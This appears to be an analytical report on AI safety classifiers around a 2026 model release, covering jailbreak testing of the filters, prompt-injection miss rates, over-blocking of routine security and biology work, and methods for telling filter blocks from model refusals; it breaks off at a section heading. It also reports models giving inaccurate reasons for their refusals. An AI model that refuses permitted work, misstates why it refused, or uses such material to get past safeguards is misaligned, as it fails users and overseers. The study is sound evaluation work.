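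The case for a wide safety margin is strongest when the subject is narrow, the possible harm is catastrophic, users are told when a request is blocked, and a decent fallback answers most of the blocked requests.

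## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was released behind broad classifiers?

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public behind a new and unusually broad set of classifiers, and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with the cybersecurity classifiers lifted. Three days later, Anthropic withdrew both. It restored Fable on 1 July with an extra classifier, then gradually loosened the restrictions over the following months.

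### One model in two forms

The classifiers that Anthropic launched with Fable covered three areas. In cybersecurity, they looked for attempts to exploit software flaws and for the other parts of an attack, such as scouting a target or moving from one machine to the next inside a network. In biology and chemistry, they sent most requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The third area was distillation, which means collecting a strong model's answers and training another model on them, so that the copy acquires some of the original's abilities. Anthropic says it had already found large-scale attempts to distil Claude, and it worries that someone could release a copy without safeguards. (The safeguard on AI development work was separate.)

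Until then, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of biology questions, all related to weapons. It said it was blocking more because well-resourced groups might want help with risky research, and because models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. They beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and a request for that help needn't mention weapons.

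Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, and therefore the same refusal training, so any real difference in their results must come from the safeguards around them. Anthropic ran a set of cybersecurity evaluations with Fable set to stop when a classifier fired, rather than hand over to Opus 4.8, which might have solved some of the tasks. Fable made no progress on any of them. Box, a cloud storage company, lists the scores from Anthropic's chart in its post *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*. Mythos 5 succeeded 88.4% of the time on a test involving vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and 83.8% of the time on CyberGym, while Fable 5 scored 0.0 on every test.

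On these tasks, the classifiers accounted for nearly all of the blocking. Refusal training, which Mythos also has, blocked very little. It might block more requests from actual criminals, because a benchmark task may contain no signs of criminal intent.

A score of zero demands less of a classifier than it seems to, because one flag is enough to end a long task. Suppose a classifier catches only one harmful step in ten, and a task has 50 such steps. If the catches are independent, the chance of finishing the task unnoticed is:

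0.9⁵⁰ = 0.005

A classifier that misses 90% of harmful steps would therefore still stop 99.5% of these tasks. The evaluations can't reveal false positives, since a filter that blocked every request about software would also score zero. They also didn't include anyone trying to get past the classifiers.

The classifiers held up well, but not perfectly, when people tried to get past them. An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. One outside partner sent Fable single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of them. Anthropic also had an automated attacker spend up to 400 turns on each of a set of simple offensive tasks, starting again or rewinding whenever a classifier blocked it. Fable resisted this better than Anthropic's earlier public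 models did. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that such protections were "speed bumps rather than barricades". Anthropic's own view is similar. It thinks that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch attackers before they use one widely.

### What it cost users

Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure counts every fallback, including those that stopped a real attack, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions affected by false positives.

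The average also doesn't show how much worse specialists fared. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that in his first tests Fable's safeguards had sent his routine work on incident response, attack detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. SC Media found similar public complaints from other security researchers, including Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force. These few early reports don't establish a rate, but they concern defensive tasks that should be easy to tell from an attack.

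The biology classifiers blocked harmless questions such as "What is protein?" by design. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, adds that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task. These users didn't get the decent answer from a weaker model that they had been promised.

Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to Mythos-class models for 30 days, even for business customers whose data it hadn't previously stored. It said it needed the data to find new jailbreaks, spot attacks spread over many requests, and reduce false positives.

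### The suspension and the return

On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that researchers had reported a way around Fable's safeguards. The order took effect immediately and barred access by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and had lifted the controls on Fable by 30 June. Fable became available again on 1 July.

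Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained the classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The 99% figure is recall on a single technique, which Anthropic trained the classifier specifically to catch. High recall on that technique is necessary, but it is weak evidence that the classifier will catch the next technique or a variation on this one. Anthropic quantified this benefit but not the increase in false positives. It said only that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which is a large part of what people use Fable for.

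AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that Fable's overall score on one outside benchmark was about 10 points lower than in June. Scores fell most on tasks that involved monitoring running software and held up better on tasks that involved connecting systems. Users complained in July that the model had become dumber. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) says an outside benchmark firm took a day to find the reason: the weights hadn't changed, but a classifier was handing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. A 10-point drop on one benchmark could be partly due to chance, but Anthropic had predicted a drop.

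### The safety margin

When it announced Fable's return, Anthropic explained that requests about computer security range from plainly harmless to plainly harmful, with ambiguous ones in between. A classifier without a safety margin would block the ambiguous and harmful requests. Anthropic adds a margin by also blocking harmless requests that don't look "very clearly safe". It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and it expected users to find this frustrating.

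The margin's obvious purpose is to catch harmful requests that look milder than they are. Anthropic argues that it also protects against minor jailbreaks. Suppose, using invented scores, that a request for an exploit normally scores 0.9 and rewording lowers it to 0.6. A classifier with a threshold of 0.7 would miss the reworded request, but one with a threshold of 0.5 would still block it. A weak trick may therefore unblock requests in the margin, nearly all of which are harmless anyway, but not the clearly harmful requests above it. The margin doesn't help against a trick that lowers the exploit request's score to 0.1.

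In July, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers were meant to block:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, moving stolen data, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block |
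| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, responding to incidents | Allow, apart from some mistakes |

Lee said Fable had passed incident response work to Opus 4.8, and incident response is in the last row. If his experience was typical, the classifiers were blocking work that even Anthropic considered harmless.

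The second row affects how to read everything Anthropic later published about false positives. A penetration tester whose client has asked for a simulated attack is doing nothing wrong, so blocking that work would ordinarily count as a false positive. Anthropic instead counts a false positive when a classifier fires on something outside its intended scope. Penetration testing is inside the scope, so Anthropic would count the block as correct. It would also count a block on a vaccine researcher's virology question as correct, so Anthropic could have no false positives and still block both people.

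Anthropic writes that the legitimate cases in that row differ from the criminal ones in who is doing the work and with whose permission. A classifier that reads only the conversation can't check either.

#### Was the margin worth it?

Anthropic's main defence is that it could either release Fable in June with very broad classifiers or hold it back for weeks or months while it built more precise ones. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that for users, the realistic alternative to getting Opus in 5% of sessions was getting it in all of them, since Anthropic was never going to give everyone Mythos.

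That argument is strong for most users. A lawyer or a web designer who never triggers a classifier gets a better model and loses nothing. The argument is weaker for people who do trigger one, because choosing Opus from the start is easier to work with than having a long task switched to another model or stopped partway through. A biologist could still go back to using Opus for everything and be no worse off than in May.

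The argument also defends having a margin, not any particular width. Anthropic could have released Fable in June with a somewhat narrower one.

### Biology reopens in August

On 7 August, Anthropic announced the reworked biology classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Its new constitution has detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and Anthropic had consulted experts inside and outside the company on the changes. Users could expect far fewer interruptions when asking about symptoms, lab results or biology coursework, and clinicians could get more help with their work.

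Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. It used captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, to show why legitimate requests are hard to distinguish from dangerous ones. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request to do the same today would look much like a request to isolate a poison.

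The 85% cut started from a very high level, so many biology questions may still have fallen back. If the June classifier blocked 95 of every 100 biology questions, a guess based on Anthropic's "almost all", about 14 would still fall back after the cut. Those questions now went to Claude Opus 5, a better fallback than Opus 4.8.

In August, Anthropic gave 85% as the drop in biology fallbacks across its products. In September, it gave 85% as the drop in how often the safeguards fired on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both can't be exactly right unless the classifier had hardly ever blocked professional research, which is unlikely. If 10 of every 100 fallbacks in June were for research that is still blocked, the other 90 would have had to fall to 5, a 94% drop, for the total to fall to 15. If the 85% instead applies only to the elementary questions, the 90 would have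 fallen to about 14 and the total to about 24. Under either reading, the change helped students and patients a lot but did almost nothing for virologists.

### Fable 5.1 and the 60% reduction

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced a new version on 1 September, reports a similar improvement in cybersecurity. It first gives the figure as 60% fewer false positives, and later as about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. These are different measurements, because an intervention can be correct. The second is worded more precisely.

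Part of the drop came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, so the classifiers no longer need to redirect those requests. They still redirect requests for penetration testing, exploit writing, and scans of compiled programs whose source code isn't available.

How much the classifiers themselves improved depends on how many of the old interventions were for finding vulnerabilities, a share that Anthropic's announcement doesn't give. The table starts from 1,000 old interventions, with two invented shares:

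| | If 300 were for finding vulnerabilities | If 600 were |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions before | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Removed by the new rule | 300 | 600 |
| Removed by better classification | 300 | 0 |
| Interventions left | 400 | 400 |

In the first case, the classifiers also eliminated 300 of the 700 other interventions, or 43%. In the second case, they were no better than before. Anthropic says the new safeguards are more precise as well as more permissive, so the first case is probably closer to the truth, but the 60% figure is consistent with both.

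The baseline for the 60% cut is also uncertain. Anthropic compares Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which most naturally means those in use since July, when the new classifier began flagging more ordinary coding. If that classifier had doubled the number of interventions from 100 to 200, a 60% cut would bring it to 80, only 20% below the June level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that false positives are below their level at the June launch, but that Fable's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

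#### What the remaining blocks cost

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic published coding scores for both forms of the model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, Mythos 5.1 solved 60.9% of the tasks and Fable 5.1 solved 55.8%. Paddo attributes the gap of 5.1 percentage points to cyber safeguards that were triggered by tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

The 5.1-point gap between Mythos and Fable understates how often the classifiers stepped in. When they did, Opus took over, so Fable lost only the tasks that Mythos would have solved and Opus didn't. At least 5.1% of the tasks must therefore have had a fallback. To use invented rates as an example, if Mythos would have solved 60% of the affected tasks and Opus solved 30%, the share with a fallback would be 5.1 / 0.30, or 17%. These estimates assume that the gap is real. On a related science benchmark, each model's score has a standard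 error of about 4 points, and if Terminal-Bench 4.0 is as noisy, chance alone could produce a gap of this size.

The older Fable 5 scored 42.0% on the same test, well below Opus 5's 52.3%, although Anthropic describes Opus 5 as the less capable model. Anthropic says the safeguards probably lowered Fable's scores. Without a result for Mythos 5, we cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the safeguards and how much from Opus 5 being better at this kind of task.

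A fallback can also expose the system to the weaknesses of the model that takes over. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's evaluations of the new version happened while the fallback model was running.

### Did the classifiers start to miss more?

Fewer fallbacks are an improvement only if the classifiers still block dangerous requests. In August, Anthropic said the new biology classifier would "still generally trigger" on such content, but "generally" could mean 99% of the time or 80%. In September, it said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. Critical is the top level of a five-level scale that Anthropic had proposed in July, so the statement does not rule out jailbreaks of high or medium severity. It is also weaker than Anthropic's claim in June that its bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak.

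Anthropic has deliberately loosened the classifiers' limits on searching for software flaws. In July, it wanted to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models couldn't find, because attackers could benefit from them. In September, it let anyone use Fable 5.1, a stronger model, to look for flaws in source code. Recall on such requests has fallen if measured by the July rules, but the September rules no longer class them as requests to block. Anthropic had a reasonable case for the change. It argues that defenders gain more than attackers from finding flaws, and the classifiers still block the step from a flaw to a working exploit. Opus 5 also already allowed the same kind of search, so the restriction on Fable was providing less protection than before.

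For everything else, answering the question would require recall figures from before and after each change, measured on the same harmful requests. The August figure is especially hard to interpret without them because the classifier's purpose changed along with its accuracy.

### Access for vetted users

The classifiers block some legitimate work that Anthropic does not plan to open to everyone. For this work, Anthropic relies on checking the people instead of their requests. At launch, it released Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, a programme it had started in April to give defenders early use of its strongest models. It also planned to let a small number of biologists use Fable with the biology and chemistry classifiers removed and the cybersecurity ones left in place.

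By September, Anthropic had two programs through which people could apply for models with modified safeguards. The Life Sciences Verification Program gave professionals Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research and development, and left its other safeguards unchanged. Anthropic developed this program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. The Cyber Verification Program offered Opus and Sonnet models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic promised to add Mythos soon. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic also announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software.

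Companies that don't want to apply can get some of the benefit through Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. It runs on Mythos, but the customer gets a finished report instead of an open-ended conversation, so there is much less opportunity for misuse.

Vetting also excludes some legitimate users. In September, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so a vaccine laboratory in Kenya or a freelance security tester faced the same blocks as the general public.

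Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes the same arrangement. Fable and Mythos are again one model, Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations can apply for Mythos through either programme. Anthropic had recently expanded both programmes, and security teams could now apply for Mythos as well as for the weaker models.

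Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks. Anthropic attributes the 0.7-point gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The gap in September was 5.1 points, but it was on a different benchmark, so the smaller gap isn't evidence that the classifiers had improved. For cybersecurity and protein design, where the classifiers matter most, the same page lists scores for Mythos 5.2 but none for Fable 5.2.

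## How can an outsider tell a classifier's block from the model's own refusal?

Developers who use a model through an API can usually tell a classifier's block from the model's own refusal, because the two arrive in different fields of the response. People who use a chat app see only what appears on the screen, where the two can look identical.

### What the interfaces return

An API response contains the model's text and fields that describe how the request ended. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier blocks Claude, the API returns a normal response with HTTP status 200, the code for success. The response's stop_reason field contains the value "refusal", and another field usually names a category, such as "cyber" or "bio". When Claude itself declines, it writes an ordinary message, and the stop reason is the same as for any finished answer.

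| Interface | Block on the prompt | Block on the answer | The model's own refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | stop_reason "refusal", no text | stop_reason "refusal", sometimes after partial text | Ordinary text |
| Gemini | A blockReason, such as PROHIBITED_CONTENT | A finishReason, such as SAFETY, with the text removed | Ordinary text |
| Azure | Error 400 with the code content_filter | finish_reason "content_filter" | Ordinary text, with no category marked as filtered |
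| OpenAI | An error, such as cyber_policy | Incomplete response with the reason "content_filter", or an error partway through | Ordinary text, or a message part labelled "refusal" |

Anthropic's interface uses "refusal" for a classifier's block, while OpenAI's uses it for an explanation written by the model. A researcher who searched both companies' raw responses for "refusal" would therefore be comparing Claude's blocks with GPT's own refusals. Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, relabels Anthropic's "refusal" as "content_filter", according to the institute's guide *Fallbacks*.

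Some of the codes have little to do with harm. Anthropic returns error 400 when a request fails its input or copyright checks. Gemini's RECITATION code means an answer may have repeated source material. Next to the catch-all code OTHER, Google notes that Gemini doesn't support every language.

An error can also depend more on the account's activity than on the prompt. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily cut off access when suspicious traffic passes a threshold, and requests then return the cyber_policy error. So a harmless prompt could fail because of what another user of the same product sent the day before.

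Other fields help locate the block. Anthropic's responses include a count of the tokens the model wrote, so a count of zero means the block came before the answer began. Azure's annotations give a severity for each harm category, even when the answer isn't blocked.

### Signs in a chat app

On Claude Fable, a notice that another model has taken over is good evidence of a block. ChatGPT sometimes displays a notice that it is running an additional safety check. OpenAI says the answer then either continues or doesn't appear, so the notice shows only that a check took place. A slow answer without a notice is weaker evidence, because a busy server could also cause the delay.

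The clearest sign of a classifier's block is an answer that appears and then vanishes. A language model writes one token at a time and can't delete text already on the screen, so another part of the product must have removed it. An answer that stops midway is more ambiguous, since it may have reached a length limit or the connection may have dropped.

A fixed sentence, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", is weak evidence of a classifier, because training can also teach a model to repeat a stock reply word for word.

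Asking the model what happened is not a reliable way to tell. Google's filters give the model no feedback when they block its answer, so the model has no information about the block. Models also give doubtful reasons for their own refusals. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models to repeat Wikipedia pages. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in about 70% of its refusals. It gave length as one reason for refusing to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, but it repeated a longer page in more than 380 cases in the data.

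### DeepSeek's app, API and weights

The Chinese company DeepSeek offers its models through a chat app and an API and also publishes the weights, so outsiders can compare a model inside the company's product with the same model running alone. The forbidden subjects are mostly political, but the comparison would work for any subject.

In the app, an answer can disappear while the user is reading it. When Fortune (2025) asked about the Uyghurs, the app typed out paragraphs on human rights violations, then replaced them with a stock message suggesting another topic.

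In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues put 80 questions to five Chinese chat services, five times each, in English and in two forms of written Chinese, and decrypted the traffic reaching their own browser. They report in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026) that DeepSeek's answers normally ended with the finish reason "stop", but the reason was "content_filter" when the service blocked something.

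DeepSeek blocked 88 of the 240 versions of the questions at least once. About 62% of its 230 blocks came after the answer had begun, often when the browser had already received most of it. DeepSeek consistently blocked the answer to the harmless question "Who is the leader of China?", probably because a correct answer contains Xi Jinping's name.

When DeepSeek blocked a question before answering, the app showed no warning. On screen, the block looked like the model's own refusal, and Ablove and colleagues could tell the difference only from the network traffic.

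DeepSeek's filter applies to its API as well as its app. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the API often returned error 400 with the message "Content Exists Risk", and at other times it returned a refusal in words. Together, these responses affected about 31% of the pages on subjects that are sensitive in China.

Running the weights on one's own machine removes the company's filters, but not the effects of training. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 wouldn't properly answer, after discarding any that other companies' models treated as unsafe. In 97% of cases, R1 gave a template-like answer favourable to China, and in the rest it flatly refused. Either way, it skipped the reasoning it normally writes first. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that independent groups have since edited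 or retrained the weights so that the model answers such questions, which they couldn't have done if an external filter were responsible.

When Naseh and colleagues gave the same prompts to V3, DeepSeek's general-purpose model, only 13.4% led to a template or a refusal. V3 was also the model behind the app that Ablove and colleagues tested, so many of the blocks they recorded probably stopped answers that V3 would otherwise have given. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions. With R1, a question that gets past the filter may still trigger a trained refusal.

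The comparison works only with the full R1's weights. DeepSeek also released six smaller models trained on R1's outputs, and these gave censored replies to at most 0.3% of the prompts that R1 always answered with censored replies. Someone who gets a frank answer about Tiananmen Square from one of these models on a laptop has learned very little about the full R1.

### Testing one harmless prompt

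Closed models need a different procedure. Mujtaba's medical-appointment requests on Azure are a good test case. They failed with the reply "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request". People on Microsoft's support forum blamed a fixed safety layer, stricter new models or busy servers, but nobody asked what the response fields contained.

Suppose the prompt was "Book me a skin check for next Tuesday morning." A tester could take these steps:

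| Step | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Send the prompt 20 times, each in a new conversation | It fails every time | An input classifier or a firmly trained refusal |
| | It fails only sometimes | The model's own refusal, or a classifier that reads the answer |
| Read the response fields | Error 400 with the code content_filter, or the finish reason "content_filter" | A block |
| | The finish reason "stop", and no category marked as filtered | Probably the model's own refusal |
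| Loosen one filter | The prompt now works | That filter was the cause |
| | The prompt still fails | Another filter or the model |
| Use the same model through OpenAI's own API | The prompt works | Something specific to the Azure setup |
| | The prompt still fails | The model's training, or similar filters on both services |
| Run the model's weights locally, if they are public | The prompt works | A separate layer in the hosted product |
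| | The prompt still fails | Training is enough to explain it, though there may be a filter too |

The response fields are the most informative and take a minute to check. If all 20 responses contained the apology as ordinary text with the finish reason "stop", the developer would do better to try another model or look at the instructions the product sends with each request than to change the filters.

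Repeating a prompt many times matters because a few attempts can mislead. After GPT-4.1 began declining to repeat some pages about abortion, Dai and colleagues re-sent four pages 100 times each. The model explicitly refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had never refused that page in the regular runs. At a 75% refusal rate, the chance of five refusals in a row is 0.75⁵, or 24%, so five refusals wouldn't rule out a model that sometimes complies. The chance of 20 in a row is only 0.3%.

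Consistent refusal doesn't prove that a classifier is responsible. GPT-4.1 refused "History of abortion" all 100 times, and its refusals in this study always came as ordinary text. Inconsistency is more useful because it is evidence against an input classifier. In Ablove and colleagues' tests, four of the five services, including DeepSeek, blocked the same questions at the input stage all five times. Across all five services, only 29 of the 349 questions that had an answer blocked had it blocked every time.

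Sending a control prompt also helps. Dai and colleagues used the page "Skilled worker", which GPT-4.1 repeated all 100 times. If the control fails too, the cause is probably the account or the connection.

The tester should change one filter setting at a time, then change it back. Mujtaba's violence and self-harm filters were already loose, so the next one to test would be the jailbreak detector. If the prompt works with the detector off and fails again with it on, the detector is almost certainly responsible. Moving the service to another region fixed Mujtaba's problem, but the move may have changed several things at once, so it couldn't identify the cause.

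Testers should keep web search either on or off throughout a test. Among questions that it didn't block at the input stage, DeepSeek's app gave an unblocked answer 22% of the time when it searched the web and 88% when it didn't. Sensitive questions may be more likely to prompt a search, but the search results may also add material that triggers the filter.

### What defeats the test

#### Fallback that persists

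After a block, Anthropic's API can send the request to another Claude model if the developer has turned this on. For about an hour, it then sends later messages in that conversation directly to the fallback model. No classifier has acted on those messages, so the responses lack the usual marker of a handover. A tester who continues the conversation may mistake refusals from Opus, the fallback model, for Fable's.

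The response still names the model that answered, and its usage record has no entry for the model the tester requested. Turning fallback off is safest. Starting a new conversation may not be enough if it opens with identical text, because Anthropic recognises conversations by a fingerprint of their contents and applies the memory across the whole organisation.

#### Hidden instructions

Companies and developers often send the model standing instructions that the user never sees, and these can differ between an app and an API even when the model is the same. Changing such instructions alone can sharply shift a model's refusal rate, as Weidener and colleagues found in protein-design tests. So when a prompt fails in an app but works through the API, the cause may be different instructions rather than a filter.

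#### Classifiers that read activations

An activation classifier works with only one main model, so a tester can't swap the model and keep the classifier. Its behaviour can also resemble the model's own, because adding an explanation to a prompt changes the activations throughout the conversation. A block that disappears after the user explains their purpose could therefore have come from either the classifier or the model.

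If the company reports the block in a response field, a tester doesn't have to infer it from behaviour. In a chat app, the tester has only behaviour to go on. *Six misconceptions about large language models* calls the boundary between a closed model's own behaviour and external filtering "empirically opaque", which is fair for apps but too pessimistic for APIs that report blocks in their response fields.

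#### Answers that change instead of stopping

A product can also have a second model rewrite a flagged answer. Reviewers read 109 such rewrites for Hu and colleagues, and 72 were refusals that fitted the user's request. Those refusals averaged 61 words, while the original answers averaged 326. A user would see a short, polite, relevant refusal that looked exactly like the main model's work, although a classifier had triggered it and the main model had written something else. Unless the company labels the rewrite, an outsider can't detect it from the wording or the finish reason. The same problem would arise with a safeguard that quietly made answers worse, as one of Fable's could in June 2026.

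An outsider can also make the opposite mistake and blame a classifier for something the model left out by itself. Dai and colleagues found that newer models such as GPT-5 sometimes replace or remove parts of a text while appearing to repeat it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's written reasoning with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics. In nearly every case, the reasoning contained more keywords from the prompt than the answer did. The paper attributes this gap to the way the model itself generates text, although it looks as if a separate filter had edited the answer. Some of the gap may come from the reasoning being longer.

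### A benchmark score of 0.023

Confusing the classifier with the model can make a capable model look useless. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) tested 25 models on logic puzzles hidden in invented letters, receipts and logbooks. In one puzzle, the model must work out who owns each crate from a harbour's records. The headline measure is how often a model solves a puzzle without being told the question, but the main table ranks the models by a secondary measure, their F1 score for recovering the hidden facts.

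Claude Fable 5.1 came last with 0.023, while GPT-6 Sol came first with 0.966. But content filters had blocked Fable on 585 of the 600 puzzles, and one more attempt failed for technical reasons. Each of these counted as zero. The average on the 14 puzzles that Fable answered was therefore about:

0.023 × 600 / 14 = 0.99

This shows that 0.023 is a poor measure of Fable's reasoning. The number is more relevant to someone deciding whether to buy access to Fable for this kind of work, because a blocked puzzle is useless to them whatever the reason. The result doesn't show that Fable is better than GPT-6 Sol, because those 14 puzzles aren't a random sample, though several were among the hardest in the test.

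Eisner reports the blocks separately and treats the affected scores as lower bounds, but many tests may not do this. In Inspect, a blocked task typically scores zero by default, the same as a task the model got wrong. UK AISI offers a setting that records an error instead.

Claims about a model's values can go wrong in the same way. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) asks models to state their safety policies and then checks whether they follow them. When the audit sent OpenAI's o4-mini the question "How do I hunt down a human?", Azure's filter blocked it, and the audit recorded a refusal. If o4-mini had said that it refuses such questions, it would have been counted as following its policy, even though it never received the question. The audit labels these cases as filter blocks, so anyone reusing the data can exclude them.

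## What do developers disclose about their classifiers?

Telling a block from a refusal would be much easier if companies published more about their classifiers. The two tables below compare what seven companies have disclosed. Where little is public about a company's own chat app, the entry describes what the company offers developers instead. Information marked "Not found" may still be public somewhere less obvious. The entries for Google, Microsoft, Meta and DeepSeek are the least certain.

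| Company and app | Says classifiers run in the app | Categories | Policy text | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | Biology, chemistry, cybersecurity, self-harm, child abuse material | Examples of restricted help | Not found |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes | Cybersecurity, biology, AI development, extraction of the model's reasoning, other harms | A chemical-weapons constitution from 2025; a list for cybersecurity | Not found for live products |
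| Google (Gemini) | Not found | For developers: four main harms and some fixed protections | Short definitions for developers | Named levels, for developers |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Not found | For Azure customers: four harms and several detectors | Definitions and sample sentences for Azure | Named levels, for Azure |
| Meta (Meta AI) | In general terms | Not found for the app; 14 in Llama Guard | Llama Guard's only | Not found |
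| xAI (Grok) | Yes | Biological and chemical weapons, self-harm, child abuse material | Not found | Not found |
| DeepSeek | Not found, though outsiders have observed a filter | Not found | Not found | Not found |

| Company | Recall | False positives on real traffic | Notice to the affected user | Changes over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% for biology, 80.6% for cybersecurity (GPT-5.6) | Not found | Sometimes, when an extra check runs | System cards with dated additions |
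| Anthropic | Over 99% on one jailbreak technique; more for research systems | Flag rates only | Yes | Dated announcements and changelogs |
| Google | Not found | Not found | Codes for developers; not found for the app | Announcements of some new defaults |
| Microsoft | Not found | About 0.12% of inputs, in one study of one product | Codes for developers; not found for the app | Not found |
| Meta | Llama Guard only | Not found | Not found | Llama Guard versions only |
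| xAI | 97% for biology, 100% for chemistry (Grok 4.1) | Not found | Not found | Model cards |
| DeepSeek | Not found | Not found | A stock message after a deleted answer, but no warning if it blocks the question | Not found |

Of the measures that matter to ordinary users, developers disclose the least about false positives. Anthropic publishes how often its classifiers act, but that figure includes both mistakes and correct blocks. Microsoft's 0.12% is the share of inputs in Hu and colleagues' replay that had a harmless prompt but still ended in a block. OpenAI publishes recall for its monitor, but recall doesn't measure false positives.

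Benchmark scores alone can give readers little idea of how often classifiers trigger a fallback. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that Fable scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Mythos 5 scored 88.0% without the extra classifiers. From those scores, a reader could infer only that at least 3.7% of attempts had a fallback. Anthropic also published the actual share, 20.9%.

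An earlier comparison of four developers, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, found decent evidence of robustness from OpenAI and especially Anthropic, though not a full safety case from either. Google DeepMind's report contained almost nothing about its safeguards. xAI mentioned "filters" without explaining what they were or how well they worked, but it has since published some figures.

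### xAI's error rates

xAI, which now also uses the name SpaceXAI, tested an input filter for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge and published the results in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025):

| | Direct requests missed | Missed with a prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3% | 20% |
| Chemistry | 0% | 12% |

A prompt injection here is text that an attacker adds to manipulate the system reading the request. xAI accurately says that the filter refuses "almost all direct requests", but one in five biology requests with a prompt injection got through, and someone who wants help with a biological weapon would presumably try more than a direct request. The card doesn't give the filter's false-positive rate or the size of the test set.

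In the same card, xAI corrects a mistake in its earlier cards. Because of a settings error, their tests of how often Grok refuses harmful requests used only the English prompts from a set in six languages. xAI deserves credit for admitting the error, which outsiders would have had trouble catching because the dataset is internal.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) repeats the "almost all" wording for the filter. It also reports that Grok 4.20 violated the policy on 30% of the tasks in AgentHarm, a test in which agents receive malicious jobs such as fraud. A filter for biology and chemistry wouldn't help with those.

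xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* describes input filters and "topical" filters against biological and chemical weapons. Grok 4.6 refused all the dangerous biology and chemistry requests in two internal test sets, but the card doesn't attribute those refusals to either the filters or the model. An outside test helps here. LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* found that the model's own judgement accounted for most of its behaviour on biosecurity requests, whereas other models LatchBio had tested relied more on classifiers. The version of Grok 4.6 that LatchBio tested last also did much better than earlier versions under the same name, so even a good outside test can go out of date without a new model number.

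SpaceXAI considers the risk of refusing routine biological work as serious as the risk of helping someone misuse biology. By that standard, a false-positive rate for its filters would be as important as the miss rates it published for Grok 4.1.

### The hidden safeguard on Fable 5

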